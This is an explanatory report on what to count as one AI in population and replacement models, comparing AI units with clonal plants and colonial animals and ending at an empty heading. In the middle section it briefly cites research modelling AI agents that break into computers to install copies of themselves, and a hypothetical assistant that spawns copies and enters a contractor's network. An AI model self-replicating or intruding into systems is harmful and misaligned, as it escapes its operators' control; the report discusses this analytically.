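# What to count as one AI in population models: instances, deployments, weight sets or lineages

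## What a replacement model needs from its unit of count

A replacement model is a set of equations that describes how one population grows at the expense of another that uses the same resources. Ecologists have used such equations for about a century to study competing plants and animals, and a few researchers now write population models that treat AI systems as a species. All of these models contain a quantity N, the size of the population, and researchers must decide what counts as one member before they can give N a value. The answer is obvious for humans but unsettled for AI, where the choice can change N by a factor of a million.

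A hypothetical AI population in its first year has three model families, each consisting of the models that a developer releases under one name. The families contain 12 weight sets in total, each a distinct collection of the learned numbers, or weights, that determine how a trained model behaves. Businesses and private users maintain 60,000 deployments, each a lasting service or agent with its own instructions, memory and owner. At a typical moment, 3 million instances are running, each a copy handling one conversation or task. All four figures describe the same machines doing the same things. Compared with a city of 300,000 people, the AI population is ten times as large if one counts instances and a fifth as large if one counts deployments, but it has only 12 members if one counts weight sets.

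### The competition equations

The best-known replacement model is the Lotka–Volterra competition model, which dates from the 1920s. It has one equation for each population:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂]

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of individuals in the two populations, and dN/dt is the rate at which a population's size changes. The growth rate r applies when a population is small and has the resources to itself; *Direct competition and mutualism*, a chapter of an online ecology textbook, gives its unit as individuals produced per individual per unit of time. K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which growth stops when no competitor is present. Without a competitor, the bracket is close to 1 when N is far below K, so growth per individual is close to r. The bracket falls to zero as N approaches K.

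The competition coefficient α expresses how much one individual of another population slows a population's growth, relative to one of its own individuals. In LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation*, for example, an α₁₂ of 2 means that each member of population 2 slows population 1's growth as much as two of population 1's own members would, and an α₁₂ of 1/2 means that two members of population 2 have the same effect as one member of population 1. Because α converts between individuals of the two populations, changing what counts as an individual changes α, along with N and K.

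The outcome of competition depends on whether each population can grow from a few members while the other is at its carrying capacity. When N₂ equals K₂ and N₁ is close to zero, the bracket in the first equation is approximately 1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁. This is positive if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁, so a few members of population 1 can then multiply. Likewise, a few members of population 2 can multiply if α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

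| Population 1 can grow from a few members (α₁₂K₂ < K₁) | Population 2 can grow from a few members (α₂₁K₁ < K₂) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Population 1 excludes population 2 |
| No | Yes | Population 2 excludes population 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Both coexist |
| No | No | The starting numbers decide which excludes the other |

Ecologists call it founder control when neither competitor can invade an established population of the other. This is the only case in which the growth rate r affects who wins, because a faster grower can build up its numbers first. In the other cases, r affects only how quickly the outcome is reached.

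In a population model of AI, a large competition coefficient (α) can't be read as a sign of danger without knowing what each population counts as one unit. The course notes *Lotka-Volterra competition* give a popular rule of thumb that stable coexistence is possible if each species limits its own growth more than it affects the other. LibreTexts warns that such statements, common in textbooks, are incorrect, because unequal carrying capacities obscure what the coefficients mean. Suppose that K₁ is 1,000, K₂ is 100,000, α₁₂ is 0.005 and α₂₁ is 50. One member of population 1 then burdens population 2 as heavily as fifty of population 2's own members, which seems to imply exclusion. But α₁₂K₂ is 500, below K₁, and α₂₁K₁ is 50,000, below K₂, so both populations persist, at about 667 and 66,667. *Direct competition and mutualism* folds K into the coefficients, and in that form the rule holds.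 When K is left out, a few large units facing many small ones will produce lopsided coefficients like these, however mild the real pressure between them.

### Five requirements on an individual

Nothing in the equations mentions bodies or species. Still, putting a number into them makes sense only if the individuals behind the number meet five requirements:

1. They can be counted. At any moment there is a definite N.
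2. They are roughly interchangeable. Each population has a single r, and a single α for its effect on the other, so an average member has to be able to stand for the rest.
3. They produce more of their kind. Unchecked growth is r times N, which means that twice as many individuals bring forth twice as many new ones.
4. They can be lost, since N has to be able to fall.
5. Each uses a share of a limited resource. Otherwise K would have no meaning, and one more member would be no burden on anybody.

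A human body meets all five. It has one skin and is in one place, so a census taker can count it. People differ in size and appetite, but within a modest range. Producing a child takes two parents and many years, and an average r can account for both facts. Death is definite and permanent. A body also needs food and a place to live, whether or not it does any work. The human case is easy because the same object has all of these properties. This is not true of every organism. In aspen, for example, one fertilised egg can grow into thousands of separate stems (the whole growth is a genet, each stem a ramet). With AI, the properties belong to different things, and working out which requires knowing how developers make a model and how it runs.

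### How a model is made, copied and run

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Developers start with arbitrary weights and have the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the weights slightly after each round to improve the predictions. They then refine the model for specific tasks, a stage called post-training. Improvements in AI capabilities increasingly centre on this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international expert assessment. The finished weights are stored in a file that can be copied quickly and exactly, and two identical files hold one weight set in the way that two printings hold one novel.

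Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how a language model runs. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes the list through a stack of blocks, where attention layers fetch information from earlier tokens and other layers process the current token. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one. A text of 11 tokens takes 11 passes through the same weights, which do not change. The program also keeps a store of intermediate results, which grows as the conversation goes on. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the calculation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions in the text. Two instances of one weight set can therefore be working from very different information.

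An instance also has no machine of its own. Successive turns of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may process many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish the physical instance, which is particular hardware running a model over a stretch of time, from the virtual instance, which is the model running in a single conversation, whatever the hardware. In this report, "instance" alone means a virtual instance, and "hardware instance" means a physical one.

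Fine-tuning trains finished weights further, usually on a smaller, more specialised collection of data, such as legal documents or a company's support records. This changes the numbers, so the result is a new weight set, while the old file stays the same. Developers can also merge two weight sets by combining their numbers.

That leaves four candidates for the unit:

- An **instance** is one running copy of a model working on one conversation or task.
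- A **deployment** is a lasting service or agent with its own instructions, memory, permissions and owner, which runs through many instances.
- A **weight set** is one distinct collection of weights, however many copies of it sit on disks or are in use.
- A **lineage** is a weight set together with the weight sets derived from it by further training, merging or other modification.

The 3 in the imagined population is the number of model families. A family isn't necessarily a single lineage, because a developer can give an old name to a model trained from scratch.

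The deployment is the least familiar of these units. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes a working prototype of one kind. Each agent has a "body" of code, tools and skills; private memories and credentials; and a human custodian who approves changes. The custodian can replace the underlying language model, and the agent remains the same agent. The prototype records a line of descent from Lucy through Adam and Seth to Enoch. Descendants inherit a copy of the body but no weights, so descent among deployments can be separate from descent among weight sets.

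### Why no AI unit obviously qualifies

AIs are hard to count even before we bring in biology. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies consult a service built on another company's model, and small, cheap agents of a third kind test the router. Months later, federal investigators want to know which AI got into a defence contractor's network. There may have been one assistant or eighteen, and the service and the small agents may or may not have been parts of the assistant. Arbel and colleagues care about legal liability, so they look for groups of AI entities with coherent goals. A replacement model doesn't need coherent goals, but it faces some of the same difficulties. Someone can copy an agent's weights without its instructions or conversation. An agent can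 also continue while its owner replaces its weights, instructions and memory one after another, until nothing of the original is left.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize problem about the motion of fluids. Whether those were 10,000 individuals or one affects what selection favours in Lo and Zhao's own model. Each instance in the model either uses some of its resources to provide a service to humans or puts everything into its own replication. Occasionally a failure strikes all the instances of a lineage together, and humans may favour the helpful ones when they restore them. Suppose that failures come in 5 percent of cycles, that helping uses 10 percent of an instance's resources and that humans restore only helpful instances. Suppose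 also that for every ten instances humans can bring back, the lineage can bring back three by itself. With the same weights and the same humans, Lo and Zhao's formulas give a favoured helpful share of about 21 percent if the instances act independently, and zero if all the instances of a lineage act as one.

The same model also shows one way to make individuals interchangeable. Lo and Zhao define an "AI instance" as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. Every unit then uses an equal share of the resource by definition, but N measures computing power rather than the number of conversations, agents or models. Without a standardized unit like this, the members of an AI population are very unequal. One instance may answer a single question and stop while another works on a program for days, and a deployment may be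 a hobbyist's chatbot or a service with a million users.

Instances fit a replacement model worst on reproduction. An instance normally starts because somebody opens a conversation or a piece of software sends a request, so doubling the number of instances today does not double the number tomorrow, as doubling the number of parents would double the number of children. Weight sets have something closer to offspring. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the trained model, with its weights frozen, as the organism. Its descendants arise through fine-tuning, retraining or distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs), and a model that succeeds in use is more likely to leave descendants. That is a reasonable reading of how developers behave, but the developers do the reproducing, and a weight set can serve millions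 of people for years without leaving any descendants.

Loss is also hard to define. An instance ends when its conversation ends, but anyone who has kept the transcript can start another from the same point. A weight set is lost only when its last copy is gone, and Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models. A retired weight set can therefore stay on a disk indefinitely with no instance running. It would still count as one member of the population, even though it uses almost none of the chips and electricity that the others compete for.

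Researchers have responded by choosing units that suit their own questions. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts digital minds by the social or economic roles they fill, because they can be cloned or forked and have no lasting tie to particular hardware. The paper's projections allow for hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) object in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the literature presupposes an answer without a framework for counting, and they propose four levels of analysis, partly by analogy with software. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model the spread of agents that break into computers to set up more agents. They count active AI systems, treating a controller and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system. Copying weights or restarting a system adds to the count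 only if it produces another active system that can itself help to add more.

These rules give very different values of N for the imagined population. If the trained model is the organism, N is 12. Crawley and Tanaka's rule excludes most of the 60,000 deployments, because a customer-service chatbot does not help to set up other chatbots. Under Lo and Zhao's rule, N depends on how much computing power the 3 million instances use, so it cannot be worked out from any of the four figures.

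## How biologists count clonal plants and colonial animals

Botanists were arguing about what to count long before anyone wrote competition equations. Clarke (2012), in *Plant individuality*, traces the dispute to 1721, when Richard Bradley described a tree's twigs and branches as separate plants growing on one another. In 1853 Alexander Braun insisted that the shoot was the true plant individual. Darwin thought the same of buds, and compared them with the polyps that make up some sea animals. On this view an oak is a population, although most people would count it as one tree. The difficulty arises because plants grow by adding repeated parts, many of which can survive if cut off.

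### Genets and ramets

The plant ecologist John Harper popularised the terms genet and ramet. A genet is everything that has grown from one fertilised egg, and a ramet is one physically separable member of it, such as a strawberry plant that has rooted at the end of a runner. An oak grown from an acorn is normally a genet with a single ramet, so the two counts agree, but a single aspen genet can have thousands of ramets.

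Harper and White (1974), in *The Demography of Plants*, argued that any theory of plant numbers needs to count both genets (genetic individuals) and their parts. An ecologist can infer a good deal about the total weight and activity of the rabbits in a field from their number, because grown rabbits are much alike. The same count is far less informative for plants, since two plants of the same age can differ enormously in size and seed production. Harper and White therefore wrote N for the number of genets and η for the number of parts in each. Births and deaths happen at both levels, and a genet dies only when its last ramet does.

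Harper and White describe an experiment in which researchers sowed plots of perennial ryegrass at densities that covered a thirtyfold range. After 20 weeks, all the plots had the same density of shoots (ramets) but still differed in the number of surviving genets. Whole genets had died, shoots had died within the survivors, and the number of shoots per genet had adjusted to the space available. Over that period, the ground therefore had a stable carrying capacity when measured in ramets, but no single carrying capacity in genets.

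Harper and White say that a species has two intrinsic rates of increase, because it multiplies its genets by setting seed and enlarges each genet by growing. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, shows the second rate on its own. One frond in a beaker buds off daughters, which separate and bud in turn. The number of fronds grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as fronds overlap and shade each other, and levels off when deaths match births. This is roughly the curve that the equations in the previous section describe for a population without competitors. But Harper and White point out that the beaker also models the growth of a single plant that falls to pieces. The number of genets increases in bursts when plants set seed, so equations with discrete time steps usually suit it better.

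### Pando

Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in central Utah, has an estimated 47,000 stems. Friends of Pando's *How Pando Works* credits this estimate to the botanists Kemperman and Barnes. Pando looks like a forest, but botanists who compared the trees' appearance suspected that they had all grown from one seed.

DeWoody, Rowe and colleagues (2008) tested the idea in *"Pando" lives* by sampling 209 stems on a grid with points 50 metres apart and comparing seven short stretches of DNA that vary between unrelated aspens. One genotype covered about 43.6 hectares and matched the boundary botanists had drawn by eye. They also found 40 other genotypes right beside it. Utah State University's *Genetic Issues and Pando* gives a later count of 52 neighbours, most of them less than 50 metres across and clustered at Pando's edges, where seedlings may have taken hold fairly recently.

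Pando's population is therefore 47,000 if we count stems, or 1 if we count everything that grew from the original seed. The stem count changes whenever a stem dies or a new one comes up, while the other count has been 1 since the seed germinated. Stems live about 110 years on average, and the roots are replaced too. Utah State University considers it unlikely that any tissue of the original seedling remains.

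The stems are not genetically identical, because a mutation in a dividing cell passes to whatever grows from that cell, including any new stems. For *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, Rozenn Pineau and colleagues sequenced more than 500 samples from Pando and its neighbours, then discarded variants that also occurred in other aspens, because those were probably present in the original seed. They identified 3,942 candidate mutations among 89 stems spread across the clone. The distance between stems had almost no correlation with how many mutations they shared across the whole grove (−0.02), although nearby stems should share more. The correlation was stronger (−0.44) among leaves sampled a few metres apart. From the accumulated mutations, the team estimated that Pando is between about 12,000 and 37,000 years old. An earlier version of the work gave 16,000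 to 80,000 years, according to Live Science's *Pando, the world's largest organism, may have been growing nonstop*.

The age estimate deserves little confidence. When the team sequenced the same DNA repeatedly, a single pass found only about a fifth of the mutations that the repeats revealed. In reports published with the paper, reviewers object that the mutation rate comes from another tree species, and one suspects from the weak link with distance that many of the candidate mutations are sequencing errors. These problems leave open how far Pando's stems have diverged, but they don't cast doubt on whether large clones contain mutations, which biologists expect in anything that grows through so many cell divisions.

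### Clonal richness

Researchers who sample a stand often summarise its two counts in one number, the clonal richness R:

R = (G − 1) / (N − 1)

Here G is the number of genets found and N is the number of ramets sampled. In Harper and White's notation, N is instead the number of genets. R is 0 if all the sampled ramets belong to the same genet and 1 if each belongs to a different one.

In *Genetic and Spatial Structuring of Populus tremuloides in a Mixed-Species Forest*, Bishop, Furniss and colleagues (2019) describe a plot in southwestern Utah with 2,742 aspen stems that looked like a single clone in every season. They genotyped 94 of the stems and found four genets, with 80, 9, 4 and 1 of the sampled stems. So R = (4 − 1) / (94 − 1) = 3/93, or about 0.03, which means the stand is nearly a single clone.

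R has three weaknesses as a way to compare stands. It ignores how the stems are divided among the genets, so it would be the same if the four genets had roughly equal shares. It also falls as more stems are sampled. If Bishop and colleagues had tested all 2,742 stems and found no fifth genet, R would have been 3/2,741, or about 0.001, for the same trees. Finally, R depends on where the sampling stops. DeWoody and colleagues' grid, with 41 genotypes among 209 stems, gives an R of roughly 0.2, several times higher than in the other plot, even though it contains one of the largest clones known. R is zero inside Pando's boundary, but the grid also included the small clones around the edge.

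### Janzen's dandelions and aphids

A genotype can settle which stems belong to Pando, but it can't settle whether Pando is one individual. The best-known argument that it is comes from Daniel Janzen's 1977 article *What Are Dandelions and Aphids?* Both organisms can produce young from eggs that no male has fertilised and that copy the mother's genes. Janzen's reasoning has four steps:

1. Evolution by natural selection works on inherited differences, so an individual, for evolutionary purposes, is something genetically unique.
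2. Sex makes new genetic combinations. A dandelion seed or an aphid egg produced without sex repeats an old one.
3. A copy therefore adds more of an existing individual, which is growth. Only sex brings a new individual into being.
4. Growth doesn't have to stay in one piece. A tree holds its leaves together with wood, and a dandelion manages without.

A field with thousands of dandelions may therefore contain only a few individuals, each possibly as big as an oak. Janzen called the dandelion "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

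The argument explains well why a clone gains from having parts in many places. Such a clone is less likely to die in one fire or flood, and it can draw on scattered patches of good soil, much as a tree gains by putting leaves wherever there is light. But critics have disputed each step of the argument.

The first two steps assume that copies are identical. Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Philosophy of Biology*, replies that even a human body is only approximately genetically uniform. It has about 10¹³ cells and 10¹² cell divisions a day, enough for every possible single-letter change in its DNA to occur hundreds of times daily somewhere in the body. If genetic uniqueness defined an individual, both a large old tree and a person would count as many individuals.

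Bacteria are a problem for the third step because they divide without sex. Godfrey-Smith imagines two strains in a dish, one of which tolerates a toxin and takes over. Biologists would call that natural selection, but on Janzen's account neither strain has reproduced unless it has mutated significantly, and one individual has merely grown.

The fourth step gives little weight to the separate lives of the parts. A ramet matures, ages and dies on its own schedule, while a genet hardly has life stages. Once pieces drift apart, they meet different weather, enemies and soils and no longer share food, so one may flourish as another fails. Clarke cites the waterweed *Hydrilla*. Every *Hydrilla* plant in Florida is female, so none can set seed, yet the species has choked waterways across the state by sprouting from tubers and dropping buds that grow into new plants. Anyone who counts only sexual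 offspring must give it a fitness of zero. Janzen's supporters answer that such success is temporary, because a plant without sex will adapt too slowly when conditions change. They may be right in the long run, but someone predicting next year's weeds still needs the number of ramets.

Janzen's position persists in a closely related form, which Gorelick (2012) defends in *Mitosis circumscribes individuals; sex creates new individuals*, a direct reply to Clarke.

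### Reproduction as a matter of degree

Godfrey-Smith argues that we should stop looking for a sharp line between growth and reproduction. Some things need outside machinery to reproduce, as a virus needs a cell to copy it. Cells contain their own machinery. Plants and animals are collectives, made of parts that can themselves reproduce, and only in collectives is it hard to tell a new individual from a larger old one. He proposes three marks of genuine reproduction in a collective, each of which can be strong, weak or absent.

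One test for a new individual is whether it begins with a bottleneck, a narrow stage between one generation and the next. An acorn begins as a single cell, so a mutation in that cell can alter the whole oak. An aspen shoot rising from a root begins as a group of cells, so it makes only a partial fresh start. Dandelion seeds and aphid eggs pass through a single cell even without sex, so they count as offspring under this test, contrary to Janzen's view.

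Another mark is reproductive specialisation. In mammals only the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm can contribute to a new animal, and in a honeybee colony only the queen and drones reproduce. Plants have much less of this, because growing tips all over the plant can produce flowers or new shoots. The last mark is integration, or how much the parts depend on each other and divide up the work, which is high in a bee colony and very low in a school of fish.

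Humans score high on all three measures. An oak matches them on the bottleneck but has much less specialisation, and an aspen sending up stems scores below the oak because its bottleneck is wider. There is no score at which growth becomes reproduction. That seems true to the biology, but it leaves field workers with a practical problem, because a census has to count whole individuals.

### The plant demographer's dilemma

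Clarke starts from that practical problem. Demographers who follow Harper's method usually count ramets but treat the genet as the individual. They record the size of a genet as

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + B − D

where g is its number of parts, B the number of new parts and D the number that have died. Growth then serves as a stand-in for reproductive success, because a genet's seed output equals its number of ramets times the average number of seeds on each. Defenders of the ramet reply that a new stem is itself an offspring, so a ramet's success is the sum of its seeds and its daughter stems. These are more than two ways of describing the same events. Pedersen and Tuomi, whom Clarke cites, showed that the two methods stop being mathematically equivalent once growth depends on crowding.

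The usual tests for an individual don't settle what to count. One test requires reproductive cells that are set aside early in life, which plants don't have. The bottleneck test seems to count everything that grows from one seed as one individual, but Richard Dawkins, who defended the test, concluded that in plants with many internal mutations the right unit is the cell. Physical boundaries don't settle the count for aspen either, because burrowing animals and sinking ground can break the roots that join two stems and turn one individual into two overnight.

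All of these tests give the same result for a pig. Clarke argues that this is because each picks out something that stops natural selection from operating among the pig's own cells. Skin keeps cells from moving between pigs, the single-celled egg removes most inherited variation, and a mutation in a muscle cell dies with the animal. Clarke therefore proposes looking for that effect directly, and counting a collection as an individual to the extent that some mechanism prevents its parts from differing in heritable ways that affect survival and reproduction. In plants, the mechanism may be a shared stem, or roots that pass food to struggling ramets. It can be partly effective and can operate at several levels at once.

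To show what goes wrong when demographers pick only one level, Clarke uses an equation by the geneticist George Price:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the value of some trait, such as growth rate, w is the number of offspring, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next. The covariance term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term, an average over all parents, accounts for any difference between parents and their offspring.

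If a demographer counts only genets, selection among the stems of a genet shows up in the last term as an unexplained difference between parent and offspring, and anyone who assumes that a genet is uniform will leave it out. For example, suppose a tree has a mutation on only some of its branches. If every branch carried one copy of the mutated gene, half of the tree's egg cells would inherit it. If the branches that carry it produce only four in ten of the egg cells, the true share is a fifth. A forecast of one half is wrong because counting the tree as one uniform unit hides variation that the next generation inherits.

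Counting only ramets leads to a different mistake. Clarke imagines stems that share food through their roots, some of which take from the common stock without contributing. In an invented example, one connected group has 80 contributors and 20 takers, and another has 20 contributors and 80 takers. In the first group, each contributor leaves 2 descendants on average and each taker leaves 2.5. In the second, where food is short, each contributor leaves 0.5 and each taker leaves 1. The average taker leaves more descendants than the average contributor in both groups, but contributors leave 170 in total and takers leave 130, so the takers' share of the population falls from 50 to 43 percent.

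A demographer who ignores the groups will measure this decline correctly but won't be able to explain it. Price's covariance can be split into a part within groups and a part between them. If we count a taker as 1 and a contributor as 0, the part within groups is +0.08 here and the part between groups is −0.18, which add up to the overall −0.10. Takers do better than contributors within each group, but groups with more takers do worse than groups with fewer.

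According to Clarke, counting only genets leads to wrong predictions, while counting only ramets leads to wrong explanations. Counting ramets is therefore safer for a single generation, but less so over a longer period. The average success of takers and contributors depends on how they are grouped, and the grouping changes as they multiply, so a demographer who reuses this year's averages will eventually get the forecast wrong too. Clarke advises measuring success at every level where there is evidence that selection operates, and expecting the answer to vary between species and even within one.

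### Siphonophores, corals and bryozoans

The same counting problem arises with colonial animals, whose parts vary in how independent they are. Zoologists call the members of a colony zooids (in corals, polyps). Zooids usually arise by budding from a founder that grew from a fertilised egg, so a colony normally belongs to one genet.

Siphonophores, the group that includes the Portuguese man o' war, are at one extreme. Some zooids catch and digest prey, some defend the colony, and others produce eggs or sperm. Most could not survive alone. The colony begins as a single cell, confines reproduction to certain members and works as a unit, so it ranks high on all of Godfrey-Smith's marks. Anyone estimating how many men o' war have washed up on a beach would count colonies rather than zooids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* distinguishes evolutionary from physiological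 individuals, and the colony is a good candidate for both.

A coral polyp is much closer to an animal in its own right. It has a mouth and tentacles, feeds itself and in many species makes its own eggs and sperm, although living tissue joins it to its neighbours. A branch that breaks off in a storm can settle and grow into a new colony, which raises the number of colonies without adding a genet. If sediment kills the middle of a colony, a diver may later record the two surviving patches as separate colonies, even though fewer polyps are alive than before. Reef surveys often avoid this problem by measuring the area that living coral covers. Unrelated individuals of the coral *Stylophora pistillata* can also fuse and share a system of internal channels, as Clarke notes, so one connected body can contain two genets.

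The usefulness of counting zooids, the individual members of a colony, can differ even among species of bryozoans, or moss animals. In some species, almost all the zooids look alike and feed themselves, so their number describes the colony's feeding capacity fairly well. In others, certain zooids have become snapping jaws or brood chambers and depend on the rest for food, so the count includes members that can't eat.

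### How the purpose decides the count

Harper and White matched the count to its purpose. A biologist studying genetics and evolution needs the number of genets, and one studying how much plant matter a field produces also needs the number of parts in each genet. In Pando, someone estimating timber or shade would count the stems and consider their sizes. Someone worried about a new disease would want to know that all 47,000 stems have nearly the same genes, because a disease that can kill one may be able to kill the others.

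Some purposes call for a unit that is neither genet nor ramet. Yilmaz and Dupré (2025), in *Plant Individuality*, argue that different fields of biology suggest different individuals, and they look for physiological ones by tracing hormones and the movement of food between the parts of a plant. In aspen, a physiological individual can include more than one genet. Roots of different genets often graft together, and excavations have found roots still alive years after the trees above them died, some of them connected to no living stems except those of another clone. Someone studying how water and sugar move through such a stand would treat the connected roots as one system, while a geneticist would assign them to two genets, one of which might have no living stem at that spot.

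## Counting running instances

The instance is the AI unit that most resembles an aspen stem. Instances of one weight set share their weights much as Pando's stems share their genes, and each works in its own surroundings. Unlike a stem, which a botanist can label and find again next year, an instance has no fixed place in a data centre, so anyone counting instances must first decide where one ends and another begins.

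### Hardware instances, virtual instances and threads

A population model could count hardware instances (particular chips running a model), virtual instances (one model in one conversation) or threads. A **thread** is the whole chain of processing steps in a conversation. Each step receives the conversation's history from the step before, even if the model has changed in between.

Hardware instances look easiest to count, since the owner of a data centre has an inventory of its chips. But the number of chips doesn't give the number of conversations, as the path of a single conversation makes clear:

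1. A user sends a message. Routing software passes it, along with the conversation so far, to a server with room for it.
2. A large model often needs more than one chip, so several chips share the calculation.
3. The same chips work on other people's conversations at the same time. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a benchmark report, describes one set-up of B300 chips under a load of 384 simultaneous agent sessions.
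4. When the reply is complete, the chips carry on with other work, and nothing runs for this conversation until the user writes again.
5. The next message may go to a server in another state. It may also go to another model, because some services choose a model for each message.

Suppose a conversation has ten replies of 300 tokens each. One model writes the first six on servers in New York and Texas, and a second model writes the other four in California. The conversation uses three hardware instances, all of which also handle other conversations. It involves two virtual instances, one for each model, and one thread. Counting every pass through the weights separately would give about 3,000, one for each token.

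### Whether anything lasts through a conversation

Philosophers disagree about which of these things a user is talking to. David Chalmers makes the best-known case for the thread in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He looks for something that processes the messages, persists through the conversation, forms a single system and has reasonably coherent apparent beliefs and desires. A weight set fits poorly because it is a file of numbers that computes nothing and doesn't change during the conversation. A hardware instance fits poorly because a conversation can move between servers, and a server can handle several conversations. A virtual instance fits better, but it ends whenever the service switches models, and a switch in mid-conversation doesn't seem to destroy whatever the user was talking to. Chalmers therefore favors the thread, which can continue through such a switch.

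*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a definition of the relation that links instances into a thread. One instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history, including the latest message and reply, as its own context. Chalmers describes this as roughly a memory relation. He argues that a thread can be a single thing even though it runs on machines in several places, and compares it to the shopping cart on a retailer's website. The cart also runs on many servers, but customers put things in it, find them there later, and still regard it as real.

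Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because of the intermediate results that a program stores as a conversation grows. Some of what it stores looks like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found a pattern of activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written any of the new line. The store carried that pattern forward, and the pattern steered the line towards its ending. A different model can't use these results, because they make sense only with the weights that produced them. It has to process the transcript again and build its own store. If it took over two words into the line, it might well choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model replaces all the old internal states, and that a conversation in which this happens probably hosts two minds in succession, if it hosts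 any.

A change of server is less drastic. The new server usually also rebuilds the store from the transcript, since sending the original would take too many resources, but it uses the same weights and gets almost exactly the same results. Beckmann and Butlin allow two readings. On the first, there is one virtual instance whose internal states the servers periodically reconstruct. On the second, each server hosts a new virtual instance that begins by repeating its predecessor's history. The ten-reply conversation contains two virtual instances on the first reading and three on the second.

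The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists, and argues in a 2025 paper on AI consciousness that users suffer from a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Each step in a conversation is a separate event, and successive steps may happen in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. The internal states at one step do little to determine those at the next. Birch compares the chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at every appointment. The doctors are still different people, however detailed the notes they leave for each other.

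*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that successive steps have far more in common than successive doctors do. The doctors would be comparable only if each had the previous one's exact brain and had seen and heard all the same things. The essay also denies that choosing tokens at random breaks the continuity. Someone who gave odds to eating a pizza, playing with the dog and going for a walk, then let a random draw decide, would still be the same person on the walk. This reply relies on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits, whatever causes it. Readers who think a person is a continuing physical thing have no reason to accept this argument.

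Beckmann and Butlin have a stronger answer to Birch because they identify specific information that passes from step to step and isn't in the transcript. Their answer works best while a conversation stays on one server. If the conversation moves, the new server has only the transcript and the same weights, which is close to what Birch described.

Congdon objects to the thread on different grounds. One could alternate two models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, token by token, and Congdon expects that the text would still be coherent. If so, a thread is at most a series of separate events, each as short as one token. Congdon also points to models that process each token with a different subset of their weights. Beckmann and Butlin answer this second point by noting that the parts of these models that carry information between tokens are the same for every token. They don't discuss alternating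 models, but on their account such a conversation would presumably contain two alternating virtual instances, while on Chalmers's account it would still be one thread.

These philosophers were trying to identify minds, not measure populations. Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether a persona might mark the boundary of a mind better than a conversation does, though they regard the evidence as preliminary, according to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on recognising AI characters. At any given moment, counting active threads normally gives the same population size as counting active virtual instances, because only one model is usually writing a given reply. The two counts diverge over time, because a change of model counts as a death and a birth among virtual instances, while the thread continues.

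Whether to count idle conversations can affect N much more. In many open conversations nothing is running, because the user is reading the last reply or has left. Including these gives a far larger population than counting only the conversations that chips are processing now.

### Dividing compute by the needs of one copy

Most published figures for running AIs come from a division:

number of copies = available compute ÷ compute needed to run one copy

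Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it in 2023 to estimate how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run. The calculation has five steps:

1. OpenAI can run the model on the chips that trained it. Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over an assumed 115 days, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.
2. A rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens of text for each weight in the model. With that much training compute, the rule implies about 500 billion weights.
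3. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, or 10¹² in all.
4. Dividing 3 × 10¹⁸ by 10¹² gives 3 million tokens per second.
5. If a copy working at a human pace produces 10 tokens per second, there can be 300,000 copies.

The first four steps estimate how much text the chips can produce, and only the last converts that into a number of copies. At a pace of 20 tokens per second per copy, the population would be 150,000, although the chips would be producing the same amount of text. Giving the pace in words instead of tokens also changes the count. In an interview, Davidson gave it as 10 words per second, and since a token is about three quarters of a word, that would mean 225,000 copies.

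Davidson then supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data as GPT-4. Training would take a hundred times as much compute, but producing each token would take only ten times as much, so the chips that trained GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it, ten times the figure for GPT-4. He repeated the calculation for GPT-6 and got 30 million copies.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 used between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, fewer than Davidson had inferred for GPT-4. Davidson's method also assumes that chips get as much done when running a model as when training one. Epoch AI assumed that chips reach only 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical speed when running a model. In long conversations, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory is often the limit.

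### How many agents the chips could run

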